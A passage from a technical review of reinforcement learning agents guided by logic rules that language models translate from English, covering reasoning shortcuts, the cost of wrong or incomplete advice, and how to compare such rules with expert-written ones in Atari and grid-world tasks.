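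In Seaquest, only the GRAIL agents completed any rescues, though their returns were far lower than the neural network's. This may be due to how the agents computed "close by an enemy", the concept that gives the neural network control. Shindo and colleagues report that BlendRL's hand-coded version gave nearly the same value wherever the enemy was. The printed code for close_by behaves much the same way, so the flaw in it is probably not just a misprint. If every enemy on the screen counted as close, the network would have control most of the time and could keep shooting instead of collecting divers.

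GRAIL's version was wider than the language models' versions, and that width suits enemies that enter from the left and right. The agent presumably learned this concept in the second stage, because the first had no enemies. However, the paper describes the spatial concepts as already fixed before that stage.

### Wrong concepts that give the right answers

Some of the concepts GRAIL learned were wrong. In Kangaroo, left_of_ladder and right_of_ladder were sometimes true of a player on a different floor from the ladder. In other cases, on_ladder was true mainly near the top floor, even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top earned such a large reward. These errors typically appeared when c was too low. The agents still earned reasonable returns, so nobody would have noticed the errors from the scores.

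The structure of the rules helps explain why the reward did not correct the concepts. The rule for going right multiplies left_of_ladder by same_level_ladder. Suppose left_of_ladder is wrongly 0.9 for a ladder on a higher level, but same_level_ladder is correctly 0. The product is 0, and the agent acts as if both concepts were right. The reward depends only on the product, so it can't determine what each concept should mean.

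Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call this kind of error a *reasoning shortcut*. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) linked these shortcuts to the optima of the training objective. The paper concerns systems that make predictions, not agents that play games. In these systems, a neural network reads concepts from an input such as an image, and logic rules turn the concepts into an answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

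In a common test, a network learns to add handwritten digits from examples labeled only with their sums. Suppose every training example shows a 0 and a 1, with the answer 1. A network that reads each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0 will also answer 1 every time. More examples like these would not expose the swap, but one example with two zeros and the answer 0 would.

A network can learn the wrong concepts even from perfect rules and plenty of accurate data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes red lights for pedestrians and pedestrians for red lights will still stop whenever it should. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these errors to symmetries in the rules. If two concepts can be swapped without violating any rule, training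 on the rules can't teach the network which is which.

BlendRL's printed rules for Seaquest contain a similar pair: low oxygen and a full load of divers both send the submarine up, and both give control to the logic policy. BlendRL computes these conditions with fixed code, but an agent that had to learn them from reward could swap their meanings and play exactly as before. The mistake would matter if somebody added the rule "go left if a shark is to the right and oxygen is low", because the submarine would follow it when full of divers instead of when low on oxygen. GRAIL's rules for Seaquest are less symmetrical, because they also have the submarine pursue a diver only if it is not full. In general, the more ways the rules use a concept, the fewer wrong meanings will fit all of them.

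*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another failure, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. The rule "If the player is on a ladder, the player goes up" holds in every state if the network never classifies the player as being on a ladder. This is a particular danger when the rules provide most of the training signal. In Kangaroo, an agent that never recognised a ladder would at least miss the reward for climbing.

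### Learning the words from labelled examples

GRAIL gives the agent code written by a language model as extra information about each concept. The alternative is to show the agent examples. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues first trained a neural network on recorded behavior in which every step had labels, such as whether the agent was at a red object. The network learned to produce these labels. The agent could then attempt any task written as a reward machine over those labels, using the network's output to compute its own reward.

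They tested this in two environments. In one, the agent saw an image of an 8 × 8 grid containing circles and triangles in three colours, and the training data came from 5,000 recordings of random movement. In the other, a simulated robot arm could open two drawers and lift three boxes. A person steered the arm to make 350 recordings, and never deliberately handled more than one box in any of them.

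The agent learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order every time, and visited all six objects in a complicated order 94% of the time. The robot learned to pick up all three boxes in sequence, although no recording showed this. It did less well at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, succeeding 61% of the time.

Learning the individual words was essential. Li and colleagues also trained a network on the same recordings to predict the rewards for whole tasks. In the robot tasks, this network predicted large rewards for behavior that earned almost nothing according to the true labels, and the agent learned that behavior.

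The robot could not learn the tasks from the labels alone, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box. Li and colleagues therefore used the recordings to estimate how close each state was to making each label true or false. For a combination such as "red and triangle", the program uses the smaller of the two labels' estimates, and for "red or triangle" it uses the larger. The agent gets a bonus when the resulting estimate rises. Without these bonuses, the robot failed at all three tasks.

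The shortcut for "and" sometimes gives an estimate that is too high. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so the estimate is high even if the nearest red triangle is on the other side of the grid. Li and colleagues proved that the method's errors are always overestimates.

This approach can also use English. Li and colleagues gave language models a list of the labels with short descriptions and asked them to write reward machines for the four grid tasks. GPT-4o got three tasks right on all five attempts. On the fourth, which needed about 10 states and 18 transitions, it got one transition wrong every time. OpenAI's o3 got everything right. The language models didn't need to recognize a red triangle on the screen, because the agent had already learned to do that from the recordings.

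In principle, this could plausibly remove the need for an expert, since a person only has to recognise a lifted box to label a recording. In these experiments, however, a hand-written program produced the labels. The grid recordings were each 100 steps long, and the five simple concepts took half a million labelled steps in total, far more than a person would want to label by hand.

Wrong labels are also more dangerous here than in GRAIL, where the agent still receives rewards from the game that can reveal when a concept is not working. Li and colleagues' agent has only its own judgement, so if it mistakes a nudged box for a lifted one, it will learn to nudge boxes and count each nudge as a success. Li and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unintended or harmful behavior even when the task's formal description is precise.

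### Symbols the agent invents for itself

An agent could form its own concepts and have a language model translate English into them, instead of being taught human words. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) tested this with STAR, an algorithm that divides an environment into numbered regions according to where the agent can reach from each one. The regions start large, and STAR splits them as the agent gains experience.

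In one task, a four-legged robot had to walk around a wall to reach a goal. In the other, it had to push a block into a pit and cross over it. Each language model received an English instruction, a text map of the regions and a list of which regions were next to each other. It had to give the sequence of regions the robot should pass through. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a correct sequence.

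With the simplest maps, all four models scored a perfect 1. With the final map of the first task, which had 23 regions, Grok scored 0.89, o3-mini 0.87, DeepSeek-r1 0.65 and Claude 3.7 0.34. So translating into an agent's concepts can become harder as the agent learns more. The models also had difficulty with the part of the second task after the robot moved the block, apparently because they did not account for the pit now having a bridge.

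The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly colleagues who didn't know the algorithm, to write separate instructions for each map. Instructions written for the most detailed map did only moderately well on that map but almost perfectly on the simplest one. The researchers concluded from this and similar mismatches that the models relied on surface patterns instead of the regions. But only three participants mentioned the regions explicitly. An instruction like "go right, then up, then left" fits every map equally well, so it is unsurprising that matching the instruction to the map made little difference.

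All four models date from early 2025 or before, and current models would probably read the maps more accurately. They would still need a map, because "Region 17" has no meaning in English and somebody has to show the language model where it is. The regions here were areas of floor, which are easy to draw. If an agent had divided up its experience in a less visual way, its symbols would be much harder to explain to a language model or a person.

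### When an object goes missing

A correct concept of an object is of little use to an agent that doesn't know the object is there. Shindo and colleagues hid objects from trained BlendRL agents in three games and averaged the results over 10 episodes per game. The agents' scores generally suffered more than the length of their episodes. The exception was Seaquest, where an agent that overlooks one of the many enemies doesn't survive long, and episodes also became much shorter.

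Leaving an object off the list can make some conditions false and others true. If a ladder is missing, left_of(player, ladder) becomes false and the rule for going right stops applying, so the agent only loses some advice. If a monkey is missing, nothing_around(player) can become true, and the agent switches to rules that don't account for monkeys. With two monkeys nearby and a 10% chance of overlooking each one, the agent overlooks at least one 19% of the time. If the chance of overlooking each one is 50%, this rises to 75%.

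Shindo and colleagues expect that training with some objects hidden would make the agents more robust. Such an agent might learn to rely less on "nothing is around", or to leave more control to the neural network, which takes the whole screen as input.

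## What happens when the guidance is wrong or leaves something out?

An agent can detect every object and ground every predicate correctly and still receive bad advice. How much harm the advice does depends on whether the agent can stop following it. *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) gives a small calculation that shows how hard this can be, even for an agent that has already learned the right answer.

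The agent has two actions, a good one that pays 1 and a bad one that pays 0. An adviser gives the bad action a probability of 0.99. The agent multiplies the adviser's probabilities by its own and rescales the results to add up to 1. It has learned which action is better, but it has to keep exploring, so it always gives the bad action a small probability ε. The chance that it takes the bad action is

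P(bad) = 0.99ε / (0.99ε + 0.01(1 − ε))

| Exploration ε | Bad action without advice | Bad action with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |

Multiplying the adviser's and the agent's probabilities also multiplies their odds. The adviser's odds are 99 to 1 for the bad action, and the agent's are 9 to 1 against it when ε is 0.1, so the combined odds are 11 to 1 for the bad action.

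Agents that choose by Q-values usually explore at a fixed minimum rate, which keeps them in the upper rows of the table. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, have no such minimum, so training can push the agent's own probability for the bad action close enough to zero to outweigh the adviser's 99-to-1 odds in favor of it. This takes a while, because an untrained agent that rates both actions equally adopts the adviser's odds. It tries the good action only about once in 100 steps, and it can't learn that the action is good until it has tried it.

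If the adviser gives the good action a probability of exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the agent has learned. The agent never takes the action and never gets the reward that would correct the advice. Plisnier and colleagues work through an example with two states. In the first, the agent can collect a reward of 1 or move to the second, where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives -10. The adviser always forces the action that gives -10, so the agent can never get the 10. A policy gradient agent learns to take the 1 and stay away from the second state, because its updates use the return that actually followed each action. A Q-learning agent does worse if it has already learned that the second state can give 10. Its update assumes that it will be free to take the best action next, so it keeps returning to the second state and receiving -10.

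A rule that forces a mistake can therefore change the agent's behavior even in places where the rule doesn't apply. If a rule made the mother kangaroo stand still whenever a coconut came near, and coconuts fell mostly on the upper floors, she might learn to stay downstairs.

Plisnier and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to errors in the advice, but they base that conclusion on the worked examples. Their simulated teacher has a setting for how often it is right, but none of their reported experiments varies it.

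### Harm from a sensible rule

A reasonable rule can still produce bad results. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) gave an agent in Kangaroo the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", which is nearly the same as BlendRL's rule for climbing. They applied the advice by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

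A rough calculation shows how a small boost can do this. Suppose the program keeps the value of "up" at least δ above the best alternative whenever the agent is on a ladder, and one alternative is to step down and stay on the ladder. If there are no other rewards, the value V of being on the ladder satisfies V = γV + δ, so

V = δ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, V is 100 times δ, so a boost meant only to favor one of two actions makes the ladder itself look valuable. An agent that has just reached the next floor may then prefer to go back. The bonus that kept the bicycle going back and forth caused the same problem. In BlendRL, the rule changes action probabilities instead of values, so it doesn't create this incentive.

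To measure the damage, Golivand and colleagues had GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, write a short list of rules that a good player should follow. They then checked how many of these rules the trained agent's policy satisfied.

| Help the agent received | Kangaroo, no enemies | Kangaroo with a monkey | Simplified Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 21% |
| Extra reward for progress | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | Not tested |
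| A rule given in advance | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | Not tested |
| Extra reward and a rule in advance | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | Not tested |
| Advice on request, action only | Not tested | 3 of 4 | 44% |
| Advice on request, action and reason | Not tested | 4 of 4 | 75% |

The drop from three rules to two is weak evidence because it involves only one rule in one setting. The paper's text also describes the rule given in advance as harmful without much extra reward, but its table shows the agent given that rule following all three rules. The loop on the ladder is more informative than the score because it shows how the harm happened.

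Advice on request worked much better. After each round of training, the program found the state where the agent was least certain which action to take and asked an expert what to do there, up to three times in Kangaroo and five in Seaquest. The expert could also name the conditions that mattered. For example, a submarine might be low on oxygen with two divers in view. If the expert recommends only "up", the advice applies only to states that match this one in every predicate, but if the expert adds that low oxygen is the reason, it applies to every state with low oxygen.

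These experiments don't test what happens when the expert is wrong, and the method's protection against bad advice looks weak. The agent follows advice only with a certain probability, which Golivand and colleagues say leaves it free to adapt if the advice is poor. But when the agent takes an advised action, the program raises that action's Q-value above all the others. Bad advice would therefore enter the agent's own estimates, and lowering the probability of following advice would not remove it.

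### Trust that fades

The idea of following advice with a shrinking probability dates from 2006. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used it to solve a problem with agents that remember advice. Their main test was the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The program divided the car's positions and speeds into 400 states. A simulated adviser recommended actions and was right 94.9% of the time, a figure taken from an earlier trial with people.

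An agent that stored each recommendation and always obeyed it did better than an unaided agent at first, but then it got worse and eventually got stuck. With advice that is 95% accurate, an agent with stored advice for 255 states, the average for a similar agent in the study, would have about 13 wrong entries. A push in the wrong direction can leave the car without the speed it needs, so even advice this accurate can make the agent fail if it can never drop it. When the agent reused stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often in each later episode, it learned the task almost immediately.

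When the adviser was right only 47% of the time, an agent that remembered advice did worse than one that forgot it. The agent that forgot received advice on about 24% of its steps, while the agent that remembered repeated its stored mistakes up to 80% of the time.

A wrong rule gives bad advice wherever its conditions hold. In the mountain car task, two rules (push right when moving right, and otherwise push left) did as well as about 254 separate recommendations. If one of the two had been backwards, the agent would have had bad advice in roughly half of all states. Bignold and colleagues didn't test a reversed rule, but they did test incomplete rules in a driving simulation that rewarded speed and penalised crashes. The two rules covered only steering away from obstacles, and the agent still did better than one without advice.

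The weakness of a fixed schedule is that the designer has to choose it before knowing whether the advice is any good. Good advice should fade slowly and bad advice quickly. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) let the agent test the advice by comparing returns. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses between following the advice and following what it has learned from the real reward.

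Choosing whether to follow advice is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, where a gambler has to pay to try each machine while looking for the one that pays best. The usual solutions assume that each option's average reward stays the same, but an agent that is still learning keeps improving. In one test, following advice gave a reward of 0.5 every time. The alternative started at 0 and rose by 0.01 with each try, up to a cap that was as high as 0.95, so it needed 50 tries to catch up. A standard method that mostly picked whichever option had given the best rewards so far stayed with the advice. A method called UPIES, which extrapolated the rising reward, picked the better option at all four caps tested.

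The same thing happened in a 20 × 20 grid where the goal gave a reward of 100 and the advice led to a nearer corner that gave 5. The standard method kept going to the nearer corner, while UPIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice. When the advice pointed directly away from the goal, it briefly misled UPIES, but a simpler method dropped it at once. The simpler method flips a coin to decide whether to follow the advice until the advice has the lower average return, then never uses it again, so it can also discard a good adviser after an unlucky start.

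In these tests the agent keeps or drops the advice as a whole. If four rules help and one does harm, average results might still be better with all five than with none, and the agent would not find out which one to remove. A designer could make each combination of rules a separate option, but five rules would already need 32 options.

Later systems have mostly gone back to schedules, including those of Veronese and colleagues, Murari and colleagues, and GRAIL.

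### What bad advice can cost

Researchers who study learning over time measure such losses as *regret*, the return that the best sequence of choices would have earned minus the return the agent actually got. Satsangi and Behboudian define regret for their problem but don't prove how fast it grows when the advice is bad. They do assume that the agent's own policy never gets worse with practice and that the policy's progress depends only on how many episodes the agent has spent on it. These assumptions allow a simple bound on the loss compared with an agent that never had the advice.

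Suppose every episode's return lies between 0 and G, and the agent follows the advice in episode t with probability p_t. In the worst case, each advised episode earns nothing and teaches nothing, so the agent is simply one episode behind. Then

expected loss ≤ G · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

Useless advice reduces the agent's total return by at most one full episode's return, G, for each episode in which the agent is expected to follow it. If the probability of following the advice starts at 80% and falls by a twentieth of its current value after each episode, the expected number of such episodes is at most 0.8/0.05 = 16. The agent then loses at most 16 episodes' worth of return, however long training lasts. If the probability stays at 80%, the bound rises by 0.8G with every episode, without limit.

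Assuming that bad episodes teach the agent nothing is optimistic in one respect, because they might teach it something false, as the ladder advice did by changing the Q-values. The bound doesn't cover such cases.

### Gaps in the guidance

Advice can also be correct but cover too little. One of Bignold and colleagues' simulated advisers knew what to do only at the bottom of the valley. Agents with this adviser ended up behaving worse than agents with none. The researchers suspect that the agents kept relying on the advice after it had stopped being useful.

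BlendRL had a better result. To test whether the neural network would make up for missing concepts, Shindo and colleagues left three facts out of the prompt for the action rules: that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest and jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. The table gives scores as a percentage of human performance.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
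| Neural network alone (PPO) | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| Logic rules alone (NUDGE) | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

In Seaquest, the network learned to line up with enemies and shoot them. The rules, in turn, filled a gap in what the network learned. The game deducts points for surfacing without any divers, so networks trained without the rules never learned to refill their oxygen.

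The omission was only partial, however, because the separate rules that divide control between the two policies list monkeys and coconuts as reasons to hand over to the network. So the guidance didn't say what to do about a monkey, but it did put the network in charge when punching would be useful. A person who forgot about monkeys altogether would have left them out of the handover rules too. No agent in the main results had a prompt that mentioned punching, so those results can't show how much the omission hurt performance.

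The network could fill this gap because the game awards points for punching monkeys and shooting enemies. Training would not have taught it a missing instruction that the game doesn't reward, such as leaving monkeys alone unless they block the way. Training can therefore complete rough guidance only where the reward encourages the missing behavior.

### Catching a bad rule beforehand

An adviser can help by admitting doubt. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an ordinary probability can't distinguish "I think it's fifty-fifty" from "I have no idea". They use *subjective logic*, which splits an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with b + d + u = 1. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability to assume without any evidence. The program converts the opinion into a probability:

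P = b + a · u

In a grid where the agent can move in four directions, the base rate for each move is 0.25. An adviser who is fairly sure that a move is good might have b = 0.6, d = 0.1 and u = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.675. An adviser who knows nothing has u = 1, which leaves every move at 0.25, so the advice has no effect. Dagenais and David set the uncertainty according to how far the adviser is from the place the advice is about, and report that even uncertain opinions improved the agents' performance.

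This protects the agent when the adviser admits ignorance, but not when the adviser is confidently wrong. An adviser with b = 1 gives the move a probability of 1 even if it leads into a hole in the ice. A rule translated by a language model also doesn't come with a reliable measure of doubt. BlendRL's rule weights don't provide one, because training sets them according to the reward, after the agent has started acting on the rules.

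A designer can also try the rules in a simulator first. With an Atari game this is cheap, though it takes more games than one might expect. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which Satsangi and Behboudian also use, limits the chance that the average of n games is off by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The test has to include at least 738 games to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Even then, it can miss rare dangers. If a bad rule applies in only one game in 1,000, there is a 48% chance that it never comes up in 738 games.

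In a small enough environment, a program can calculate the return exactly instead of sampling it. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) used exact calculation to test changes to a set of rules. The environment was a two-room grid with 16,944 reachable states, in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A program trained a neural network on the task, then turned the network's choices into an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The agent follows the first rule whose conditions hold.

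If r lists the agent's reward in each state under the rules, and M gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the state values v satisfy v = r + γMv, where γ is the discount factor. The program solves these equations for the old rules and for the edited rules, and accepts the edit only if the return from the start rises by at least a set margin. Because every accepted edit raises the return by at least that margin, and the return can't exceed the optimum, the process has to stop.

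Garrido-Merchán gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, three faulty rule lists that came from networks with too little training. Claude found that an extra condition kept the rule for walking to the key from applying next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key was stranded. Claude wrote four edits, and all four passed the exact test. The returns of the three lists rose from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.344 to the best possible value, 0.812. A random search for edits reached the same value after evaluating 65, 98 and 57 candidates, while Claude needed one, one and two.

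The test rejected none of Claude's edits, so the study has no example of it catching a language model's mistake. The test would reject any single edit that lowered the return, and it presumably rejected many useless edits from the random search. The result is still encouraging evidence that language models can repair rules, but it covers only three lists and comes from an interactive session that can't be rerun exactly.

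The test can also reject good rules. If a list lacked both a rule for picking up the key and a rule for opening the door, adding only one would not get the agent to the goal, so neither would pass. The method needs a complete model of the environment and few enough states to list, which rules out most games and nearly all real tasks.

The paper also has a theorem that limits the damage from rules that nobody corrects. It compares a rule list with the network it came from, but the proof works equally well if the best possible policy takes the network's place. Let d be the share of states in which the rules pick a different action from the best policy, counting each state by how often the best policy visits it, with later visits discounted. If no single reward is larger than R in size, then

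J(best) − J(rules) ≤ 2Rd / (1 − γ)²

where J is the expected return. The loss is proportional to how often the rules are wrong, but (1 − γ)² can make it enormous, because one wrong step might leave the agent somewhere it can never recover from. With γ at 0.99 and R at 1, the limit is 20,000 times d. Two returns can never differ by more than 200 in this case, so the theorem is informative only if the rules are wrong less than 1% of the time.

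Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. In one set of runs, the rules differed from the network in about 5% of states. The bound was about 994, but the rules' return was 0.073 higher than the network's. How much each mistake lowers the return can matter much more than how many mistakes there are, and counting mistranslated rules does not measure that.

### When the reward is wrong

Nearly all these safeguards treat a lower return as the sign of a bad rule. That is reasonable in the grid with the key and the door, where the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, so the reward reflects the task. In Kangaroo, it would defeat the purpose of much of the guidance. If a person added the rule "ignore monkeys unless one is in the way", the return would fall, because punching monkeys earns reward. An exact test would reject the rule, a bandit would learn to avoid it, and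 a fading schedule would remove it just as the agent was discovering how much reward fighting earns.

In GRAIL's results with enemies, the agent reached the joey far more often with the experts' concepts but got a higher return with Claude's. Such a filter would therefore discard the experts' concepts.

A mask would enforce the rule, but it would also enforce a mistaken one. A program can't use the return alone to distinguish a wrong rule from one that corrects the reward.

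Golivand and colleagues' measure is an exception, since it compares the agent with a list of good rules instead of the reward. But GPT-5 wrote the list, so any errors it made about the game would make the measure less accurate. Another option is to keep Garrido-Merchán's acceptance test but change what it maximises, for example to the number of joeys rescued per game. A person would have to decide what to count and write the code to count it.

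## How do rules drawn from English compare with rules written by experts?

Experts write faulty rules too. In the spacecraft example, the experts' formula required the GPS signal to come back eventually, which presumably nobody meant to require. A language model that makes more mistakes than an expert could still be the better choice if it is much cheaper and the agent can recover from the mistakes. Very few researchers have directly compared the rules they write.

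### What a fair test needs

A fair test would change only where the rules come from. In some runs, the agent would use rules written by an expert. In others, it would use rules that a language model had translated from English written by someone who plays the game well but doesn't know formal logic. All runs would use the same agent, game, amount of training, list of objects, valuation functions and neural network, and the rules would enter the learning process at the same point.

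But an expert both decides what the agent should do and writes it in a form a program can run. The test measures different things depending on who does each job.

| Who decides what the agent should do | Who writes it formally | What a comparison with an expert's rules would measure |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | A language model | What the translation loses |
| A player who knows no logic | An expert | Whether the player's advice is as good as the expert's |
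| A player who knows no logic | A language model | Whether English can replace the expert altogether |

The test would need several experts and several players, because with one of each it would only compare two people. Both groups would need the same number of chances to watch the agent and correct the rules. The test should count completed tasks as well as points, because in GRAIL's games with enemies, the Kangaroo agent that scored the most points was not the one that rescued the joey most often.

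Kuhlmann and colleagues came close to such a test with their robot soccer players, but they did not run English versions of their formal advice through their translator and give the output to the same players. Doing so would have measured what the translation lost.

### What BlendRL's scores measure

Shindo and colleagues report BlendRL's results as *human-normalised scores*, which put random play at 0 and a human player at 100:

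score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On this scale, BlendRL far outscored NUDGE in all three games, by 474 to 112 in Kangaroo, for example. According to the appendix on training, the NUDGE agents used the same rules as the BlendRL agents, but the main text describes NUDGE as searching for rules with the help of a trained neural network. If the appendix is right, both systems had the rules that GPT-4o wrote, and the gap shows the value of adding a neural policy and a way to switch to it, rather than an advantage of English over the older way of getting rules.

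The raw scores include some other useful comparisons.

| | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 216 | Not given |
| Human | 2,739 | 4,425 | 7,320 |
| Neural network (DQN) | 2,696 | 2,794 | 253 |
| Neural network (PPO) | 790 | 837 | 2,080 |
| NLRL, rules from templates | 3,034 | 75 | 29 |
| NUDGE, rules only | 3,058 | 64 | 122 |
| BlendRL | 12,619 | 4,204 | 3,541 |

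If NUDGE did use GPT-4o's rules, its scores show how well those rules work on their own. They beat the human score in Kangaroo, where there are few enemies, but did worse than random play in Seaquest. NLRL scored almost the same as NUDGE in both games, so the source of the rules may have mattered less than the limits of playing by rules alone. The evidence for this is weak, because the paper gives no training details for NLRL and templates are not the same as an expert's finished rules.

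The size of BlendRL's lead also depends on the neural baseline. PPO is the natural choice because BlendRL trains with it, but DQN scored more than three times as high as PPO in both Kangaroo and Seaquest. In Seaquest, BlendRL's lead is 400% over PPO and 50% over DQN.

Shindo and colleagues obtained the figure of 474 on a modified game, with the falling coconuts removed, the starting position randomised and the first stage repeated. The human score presumably comes from the ordinary game, so the agent may not be nearly five times as good as a person at the same task.

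In another test, the researchers removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. The PPO agents scored zero in all three games. BlendRL agents averaged returns of 187, 113 and 263 over 10 seeds, though with standard deviations above 100 in each game. A rule about ladders still applies when the enemies are gone, but a network that has learned to earn points by fighting can no longer earn them that way.

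This is good evidence for having rules, but it doesn't show that rules drawn from English are better than rules written by experts, because an expert's rule for climbing ladders would presumably have passed the same test.

### The expertise left in the prompts

Shindo and colleagues meant their method to make the expert unnecessary, but people still supplied a good deal.

| Ingredient | Source in BlendRL |
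|---|---|
| The strategy for each game | The researchers, who wrote roughly one English sentence for each rule |
| When to trust the rules and when to trust the network | The researchers, in two more sentences per game |
| The format of a rule | The researchers' template |
| Worked examples of rules | A trained NUDGE agent, with English that the researchers added |
| Objects and their positions | OCAtari, an earlier tool that two of BlendRL's authors helped to build |
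| The link from each rule to a joystick movement | Code for each game |
| Names of predicates and wording of the rules | GPT-4o |
| Valuation functions | GPT-4o or the researchers, depending on which paper is right |

The first row matters most. In the Kangaroo instructions, every sentence about ladders requires the player character, a mother kangaroo, to be on the same level as the ladder. Whoever wrote this already knew that she would otherwise walk towards ladders she couldn't reach. Someone who plays the game but hasn't thought about how the rules work would more likely say "climb up to the joey", and Shindo and colleagues don't report what GPT-4o does with an instruction like that. In terms of the earlier table, an expert decides what BlendRL's rules should say and a language model writes them.

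The English could be reused. GPT-4o received the same three sentences about ladders for Donkey Kong as for Kangaroo, and training then gave the resulting rules different weights. The weights for going up, right and left were almost equal in Kangaroo and were 0.88, 0.47 and 0.18 in Donkey Kong. Three rules written in logic would carry over just as easily, though, since both games have ladders and floors.

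### Two accounts of who wrote the code

The last row of the table is uncertain because the BlendRL and GRAIL papers disagree about who wrote the valuation functions. BlendRL credits GPT-4o, while in GRAIL Shindo and colleagues call the functions "hand-crafted", even though three of the four authors are the same on both papers.

Indirect evidence supports each account. In GRAIL's tests of Kangaroo without enemies, unadjusted functions written by GPT-4o scored less than a third as much as the experts' functions. This makes it unlikely that BlendRL's high scores came from unedited GPT-4o code, although the prompts may have differed. But the printed functions contain errors that a careful expert would probably have noticed, such as a closeness test whose value rises with distance.

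GRAIL's test without enemies also comes closest to a fair comparison in this group's work, because only the source of the functions changed while the agent and the rules stayed the same. The experts' functions beat the language models' unadjusted ones in both games where GRAIL reports them. However, the test compared only the code behind the rules' conditions, so whether an expert's rules work better than rules translated from English remains an open question.

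### Advice programs written by a language model

The comparison works better in a formal language that experts already use for advice, because an expert and a language model can then write the same kind of program. *RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such language, in which a program can recommend actions and describe the reward or how the environment behaves. A parser turns the program into a partial policy and a partial model of the world that a learning agent can use.

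In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write such programs. The tasks are in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent typically sees only the 7 × 7 area in front of it. In the easiest task, Empty, the agent walks to a goal square. In Unlock, it picks up a key and opens a door. UnlockPickup adds a box in the next room, and the agent must drop the key before it can pick up the box. BlockedUnlockPickup also puts an obstacle in front of the door.

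The prompt contained RLang's grammar, annotated example programs, a description of the task and, optionally, a strategy in English. Claude wrote the policy and the conditions, one of which checks whether the square directly ahead contains a key. Kadkol and Wong then ran each program, watched what the agent did and described any failure to Claude in English. The program for Empty needed no corrections, and the one for BlockedUnlockPickup needed about six.

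Kadkol and Wong describe the resulting demonstrations as having "effectively no human cost". Six rounds of watching and commenting take little effort compared with steering an agent by hand, but the person has to recognise a failure and describe it usefully. They need to know the task but not RLang, which reduces the expertise required.

Claude's program for Unlock also shows what this kind of checking can miss. In the condensed version that Kadkol and Wong published, the policy goes through these steps in order and takes the first that applies:

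1. Walk through an open door directly ahead.
2. Toggle a closed or locked door directly ahead.
3. Pick up a key directly ahead.
4. Go towards a key if one is visible.
5. Go towards a door if one is visible.
6. Otherwise, explore.

A comment next to the fifth step reads "key already held", but the code checks only that no key is in view. If the agent sees the door before the key, it will walk up to the door and try to open it without a key. This will change nothing, so it will try again at every step until the episode ends. The full program may contain the missing check, but someone who read the comments in the published version would think that the program handled this case.

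An agent that learns from the program can escape such loops. During training, Kadkol and Wong's agent follows the advice on 25% of steps at first, acts at random on another 25% and otherwise follows its own estimates. The share of steps on which it follows the advice falls to 2.5% over the first fifth of training.

### How good does the advice have to be?

Kadkol and Wong also wrote three RLang policies by hand for each of three tasks: a bad one, a good one and a better one. They intended these to imitate the range of quality they had seen from language models, not to represent an expert's best effort. In Empty and Unlock, agents reached similar returns within a million steps whichever policy they started from. In UnlockPickup, agents with the bad policy levelled off at a return near 0.1, while agents with the other two started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

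An easy task may not be a fair test. Experts and language models could appear equally good at writing rules even if their rules differed a great deal, because the agent would learn the task anyway.

The researchers tested which faults matter by taking a program by Claude that solved UnlockPickup perfectly and replacing one or two of its eight skills with random actions. This program's task was easier than the Unlock program's because it had access to the full state of the grid, and the researchers supplied commands such as go_to(key), so Claude did not have to work out how to move towards an object.

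The agent learned from the damaged programs by a method called *value warmstart*. First, a neural network learns to imitate the program. The network then plays 200 episodes, and a second network learns to predict the return V(o) that follows each observation o. Finally, the agent's Q-values start at

Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a

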